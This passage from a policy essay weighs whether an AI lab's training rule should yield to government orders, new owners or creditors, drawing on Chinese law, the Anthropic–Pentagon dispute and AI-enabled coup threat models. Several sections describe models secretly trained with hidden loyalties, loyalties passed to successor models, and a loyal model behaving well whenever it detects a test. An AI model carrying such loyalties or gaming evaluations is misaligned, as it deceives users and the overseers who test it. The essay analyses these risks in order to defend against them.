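Chinese law imposes broader duties of assistance. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request the help they need. The law doesn't mention AI models, and Article 8 requires the agencies to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. But the law doesn't require agencies to get a court order before requesting help, and a company that obstructs them can face penalties.

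China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, address training directly. They apply to services offered to the public in China, and providers must uphold "core socialist values". If a model produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to correct the problem through measures such as further training, and to report it to the authorities. Under Article 19, regulators who inspect a service can require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give the regulators technical support. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

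The authorities can also exert influence from inside a company. China's Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for a Communist Party organisation to operate. The state sometimes also holds a small stake with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

A Chinese lab could adopt the example rule, which might restrain the lab's executives but would offer little protection against the state. Companies can challenge many official decisions in court, but the Administrative Litigation Law excludes acts of state in fields such as defence, and the Communist Party leads the courts.

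### A secret order to add a hidden loyalty

Suppose a US court secretly orders a lab to train its model to favour American interests whenever a foreign ministry uses it, and forbids the lab to disclose the order. No US statute clearly authorises such an order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a special court order companies to give technical help with surveillance, but it doesn't mention changing a product's advice. In this test, the court has found the order lawful anyway.

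Some employees, perhaps about ten, would have to know about the order. An executive and a lawyer would receive it, and a few engineers would write the sample answers and run the training. If the lab followed its rule honestly, the two signatories would need to know what they were approving. The staff who test new models would also need to know, unless the lab expected them to miss the change. Directors, trustees and the auditor might never find out, since secrecy orders often limit disclosure to lawyers and the people needed to carry out the order.

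Telling too few people about an order can backfire, as Yahoo reportedly found. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its users' incoming email for US intelligence. The chief executive and the general counsel had asked the email engineers to write it without telling the security team, which found the software within weeks and at first thought hackers had planted it. The head of security resigned when he learned the truth. Yahoo called the report misleading. If the report is accurate, independent testers who don't know about an order may have a good chance of noticing its effects, but they can then be bound to secrecy too.

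The lab could challenge the order, though probably in a closed court. Yahoo challenged earlier surveillance demands this way and lost before a secret appeals court in 2008, after the government threatened fines of $250,000 a day. The court published a redacted version of its decision the next year without naming Yahoo, which couldn't reveal its role until 2013.

Almost nobody else would be able to sue. The foreign ministry wouldn't know that the model had changed. Even users who suspected something might fail, because in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013) the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance by people who couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. A signatory could resign or refuse to sign, but explaining why in public might be a crime. It would be safer to complain through legally protected channels to an inspector general or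 a congressional intelligence committee.

The lab could prepare by adding a duty to challenge any secret order that would change a model's goals, and by giving each signatory a lawyer whom the executives can't dismiss. The signatories could then press the company to go to court. But if they and the executives agreed with the order, nobody outside the group would know that the lab had broken its promise.

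## Whether a private training rule should be able to resist these pressures

A buyer, a bankruptcy court or a government can often find a legal way past a private training rule. Some people think they should be able to, because nobody elected the lab that wrote the rule. Others reply that people most need a rule about a model's loyalties when someone powerful wants that rule removed.

### The case for yielding to a government

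The argument for yielding has three premises:

1. An elected government answers to voters and courts. A company answers to courts, but not to voters.
2. A lawful order carries the government's authority.
3. If a company's rule could defeat such an order, the company would have the final say over a public matter, like a sovereign in its own field.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) argues that legislatures, treaties and the public should decide whether AI is used to choose bombing targets, rather than leaving it to "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". The case for giving voters a say is hard to dispute. When a company publishes the values it trains into a model, people learn what those values are, but they haven't agreed to them. In a 2023 experiment that Abiri cites, Anthropic and a partner organisation asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model,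 and the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own by only about half. However, 1,000 Americans can't speak for Claude's users in other countries either.

Rozenshtein is also sympathetic to the military. In *The Pentagon Designates Anthropic as a Supply Chain Risk* (Wittes and Rozenshtein, 2026), he says that if there is going to be a military-industrial complex, the military side should run it. A Trump administration official more bluntly accused Dario Amodei of having a "God complex", according to Finviz (2026).

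But Rozenshtein thinks a company selling to the military has every right to insist on its conditions, and the government has every right to say no. Benjamin Wittes, who was interviewing him, adds that a military that buys a fighter jet decides how to use it, whereas anyone who buys software is buying a licence with conditions.

A company that refuses to sell is sovereign only if the government can't get what it needs elsewhere. That condition was nearly met in February 2026. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), Claude was the only frontier AI tool that US officials could use with secret information. Abiri writes that the military kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran, after Trump's ban, because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. By May the government had other suppliers for classified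 work, which made it much harder to argue that Anthropic alone was deciding what the military could do.

After the Pentagon confirmed the supply-chain designation, Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic saw no choice but to challenge it in court. Suing means accepting that a judge can rule against the company, so Anthropic didn't claim the final say either.

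It is also unclear how much democratic authority the Pentagon's demand had. The technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that unless Anthropic left decisions about its models to Congress and the president, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei. Gruber (2026) replies that Congress played no part in the dispute. Hegseth had set the "any lawful use" policy in a memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Abiri's argument for public institutions supports a statute much better than it supports a memorandum.

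Thompson's argument is partly about power. A summary in *Higher Powers and Lower Macs*, from his newsletter Stratechery, calls Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* quotes his warning that "the ones with guns aren't going to tolerate it" and objects to the reasoning. If that warning is correct, a lab should plan for losing, but the warning doesn't show that the lab ought to lose.

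### The case for yielding to owners and creditors

Owners and creditors claim a say because they pay for the rule, not because they speak for the public. A delayed training run, a lost customer or a lower bid in bankruptcy costs them money, while the trustees who insist on the rule lose nothing. People who pay for a decision usually have the most reason to notice when its cost has become unreasonable. The argument for letting investors override a mission body starts from the same point.

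One answer is that most investors and lenders knew about the rule and could allow for it by paying less for shares or charging more interest. That answer is weaker for a small supplier or an employee with unpaid wages, who probably never read the rule.

The owners also don't bear all the losses. If a new owner trains a model to favour his other businesses, the people who rely on its advice are harmed, and most of them have no shares to vote. The principle that whoever bears the losses should decide would give them a say too. Owners therefore have a strong claim to decide how slow and expensive the approval process may be, but a weaker claim to stop outsiders from checking whose interests a model is trained to favour.

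### The case for resisting

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and an order can fail if enough soldiers or officials refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, because a leader could replace those people with systems that obey only him. They describe three dangers:

- AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to one person.
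- A model could have a secret loyalty and pass it on to the later models it helps to develop.
- A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack an army's equipment.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI that companies use internally. Traditional coups need many conspirators, and people who act through others leave paper trails. Perhaps ten employees would have had to know about the secret court order to add a hidden loyalty to a model. If AI systems wrote the sample answers and ran the training, one or two people might be enough.

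The example rule deals with loyalties, because somebody has to train them into a model, but it does nothing about exclusive access to a model. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities on its own, has made one danger of exclusive access feel much closer. Without retraining any model, someone with a model like that might seize or disable enough autonomous weapons to decide a constitutional crisis.

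Disobedience has also prevented accidents. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false and reported a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI can allow this kind of human disobedience. It suggests countries might even want their adversaries to keep people in control.

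A developer can train a model to refuse some orders, and Anthropic tries to do this with *Claude's constitution*. The document tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But it covers only the general-access models. Abiri notes that Anthropic told *Time* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* finds it very unclear what Claude should do when the people in charge of it are illegitimate. A trained refusal also lasts only until somebody trains it out, so it still matters who is allowed to retrain the model.

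One objection that readers of the coup report raised online was that a leader who took the danger seriously might respond by installing his own allies to supervise the labs. Another was that if developers gave a model fixed values to guard against misuse, and the values turned out to be bad, nobody could correct them. The second objection favours a rule like the example rule, which allows the model to be corrected but restricts who can correct it. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggests a middle course in which AI systems follow the law and company rules, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people instead of obeying a chief executive or a president.

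A third objection was that a takeover by a person could be the lesser evil. Suppose it would destroy 10% of the future's value, while a takeover by AI systems would destroy all of it. A human takeover would then be worthwhile if it prevented an AI takeover that was more than 10% likely. The reply was that these risks aren't independent. A coup leader has to trust his AI systems, and if they do hand him power, they were probably obedient enough that an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If the chance of an AI takeover were only 3%, the coup would destroy 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 3%.

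The argument for resisting is still speculative, because no one has carried out an AI-enabled coup and armies still depend on people. But the report lists the leaders of AI projects, not just governments, among those most likely to attempt a coup, and considers them the greatest risk for secret loyalties. It therefore supports dividing control over training among several institutions rather than giving a lab the final say.

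### Four test cases

The two arguments lead to different conclusions when a specific party wants a specific change. In the table, a "permanent refusal" means the lab's rule can stop the change for good.

| Who wants what | Do they answer to voters and courts? | Do they have legal authority? | Would a permanent refusal give private people too much power? | Would the change remove a check on power? |
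|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government in a declared war wants to remove a refusal | Yes | Yes, if a statute covers retraining | Yes | Only if the model replaces people who might refuse |
| An official wants the model to be loyal to him | Less so after the change | No | No | Yes |
| A new owner wants faster training | To courts | Yes | Not if the owner can still shorten the process | Not through speed alone |
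| A new board wants to undo a bias towards the founders, who block it | To courts and stockholders | Yes | Yes, the founders | No, it would restore one |

Suppose Congress has declared war and passed a law that clearly covers retraining. The Pentagon orders a lab to retrain its model to stop refusing to help select targets. The lab should yield, because every premise in the case for yielding holds. If officers still approve each target, they can also still refuse, so the change leaves that human check mostly in place.

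Real orders will rarely have so much authority. Presidents since the Second World War have fought wars without formal declarations. Wittes points out that Hegseth acted against Anthropic on a Friday evening, and that Americans woke up on Saturday at war with Iran.

An official who orders a lab to make a model loyal to him personally has no lawful authority to do so, since his powers belong to his office. The change would also make him less answerable to voters and courts, so the argument for yielding doesn't support his order. But he would describe the order differently, asking for a model that "follows the chain of command", with himself at the top.

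The signatories could test for the difference by simulating a change of office-holder to see whether the model follows the successor, and then telling it that a court has declared an order illegal to see whether it stops carrying it out. A model with an ordinary duty to the government should pass both tests, but one with a secret loyalty might also pass by behaving well whenever it detected a test.

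Suppose the example rule delays each of a new owner's 50 training runs a year by two days, and each day of delay costs $5 million in late revenue. The rule then costs the owner $500 million a year. If the lab pays independent signatories to be on call and the delay falls to half a day, the cost of delay falls to $125 million a year, and the trust should agree to that change. The trust should be more suspicious if the owner rejects the faster process and insists on removing the second signature, because speed would no longer explain the request.

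Suppose a lab's founders have trained its model to favour their interests, and later lose control of the board. The new directors want to retrain the model, but the two signatories are old friends of the founders and refuse to sign, so the example rule now protects the disloyalty it was supposed to prevent.

According to an article in Lawfare, a political constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude isn't meant to do this. The example rule comes closer, but only if the founders can't choose who applies it. The trust should appoint the signatories for fixed terms, and a court or somebody else outside the lab should be able to replace them if they have a conflict of interest. The rule could also make it easier to return to an earlier approved version of the model than to give it new goals.

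### Where the two sides could agree

A government that decides how to use a model it has bought mostly affects its own operations, but deciding the model's goals may affect everyone who uses it. Both sides could accept that a government needs clearer legal authority to change a model's training than to change the terms of a contract.

Anthropic's objections in February were about how its model would be used. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies, but said the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the department's request. The government was less clear about what it wanted. The Center for American Progress quotes an Axios report in which an official spoke of making Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards". That could mean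 changing the terms of use or retraining the model.

Retraining a separate copy for the government would protect other users, but it would do less to address worries about a coup, because a military copy is the one a coup leader would most want to control.

Secrecy weakens the case for yielding to a government order, because voters can't punish a government for an order they never hear about. But governments have good reasons to hide what a military model can do. Both sides might accept an order with secret contents if a judge and a congressional committee knew it existed and could read it.

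Almost everyone agrees that a lab should obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but people disagree about who decides which orders are lawful. The Center for American Progress thinks Anthropic had reason to worry about a promise of "lawful" use, because federal courts had repeatedly found this administration's actions unlawful. Rozenshtein adds that the Pentagon can change its current guidelines for autonomous weapons, so a lab can't count on them staying the same. The government has a conflict of interest when it judges its own orders, and so does a company that judges them for itself.

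Foreign governments make the problem worse. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute warned that other countries could copy Washington and threaten to blacklist American companies unless they met those countries' demands. A lab that obeyed every locally lawful order would obey even governments that voters cannot remove. The case for yielding applies only to governments that answer to voters and courts. It gives the lab no duty to obey other governments, though the lab may have to leave their markets.

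### Delay instead of a veto

A trust with a veto can block a change permanently, while a trust with only a power of delay can block it for a fixed time so that a court or legislature can review it. The British House of Lords has had only a power of delay over most bills since 1911. It can now hold them up for about a year, after which the elected House of Commons can pass them without its consent.

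The right length depends on the order. Let *v* be the chance that the order is valid, *q* the chance that a court would stop an invalid one in time, *H* the harm an invalid order would do, and *c* the daily cost of holding up a valid one. A delay of *d* days is worth having if:

(1 − *v*) × *q* × *H* > *v* × *c* × *d*

Suppose an order is 95% likely to be valid, a court would catch half of all invalid orders, an invalid order would do $10 billion of harm, and each day of delay costs $20 million. A delay for court review is then worthwhile if it lasts no more than about 13 days. If a war raises the daily cost to $100 million, the limit falls below three days. If the order instead concerns a personal loyalty that could do $100 billion of harm, and the daily cost is still $20 million, the limit rises to more than four months.

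Nobody can really measure the harm of a stolen election in money, but the comparison suggests that one fixed delay won't suit every order. A very short delay may also be useless, because it would end before any court had acted. Anthropic waited 17 days for the first ruling in its favour after it sued in San Francisco.

A lab can impose a delay on a new owner through its charter or a contract, but executives who delayed complying with a valid order under the Defense Production Act could go to prison. Congress would have to amend the Act to impose a delay on the federal government.

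Some officials would object even then. Rozenshtein imagines a government lawyer telling a judge that the mere possibility of having to call Amodei for permission is "totally intolerable". That is a good objection to a supplier who can interrupt a military operation, but a weaker one to a pause before training begins, since the lab needs time to prepare the run anyway and the military can keep using the version it has.

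### Orders that officials must write down

The example rule could give way to a government order only if the order was in writing, named the responsible official and cited the law that allows it. Someone outside that official's chain of command would also have to review the order, and the outside auditor would have to log the training run.

This would meet much of what each side wants. An elected government could still get the model it had lawfully ordered, but an official couldn't get it secretly and would have to expect a judge, a committee or a successor to read the order one day. The rule would restore some of the written record that *AI Behind Closed Doors* expects AI to remove, and a leader would again need the cooperation of a few other people.

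But a leader who controls those people can meet every condition. In August 2002, US Justice Department lawyers approved waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods in secret memos to the CIA. The memos cited the law, and the CIA used the methods. The department withdrew the main memo only in 2004, after it leaked. Such paperwork can even make a bad order easier to carry out, because each person can point to somebody else's approval.

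Who reviews the order therefore matters more than its form. An inspector general inside the department would be a poor choice, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a single night in January 2025. A federal judge is much harder to remove, but would also need to hear from the lab, because a reviewer who hears only the government's side will rarely find a reason to refuse.

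Even an honest review may not be enough when a government orders a lab to make a model loyal to a particular person. If a lab removes a refusal and a court later rules against the removal, someone can order the lab to restore the refusal, although the government may still have its copy of the altered model. After a coup, there may be nobody left who can give that order. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they recommend on the way to seizing power. A lab should therefore accept a written and reviewed order to remove a refusal in wartime, but should refuse any order to create such loyalty.
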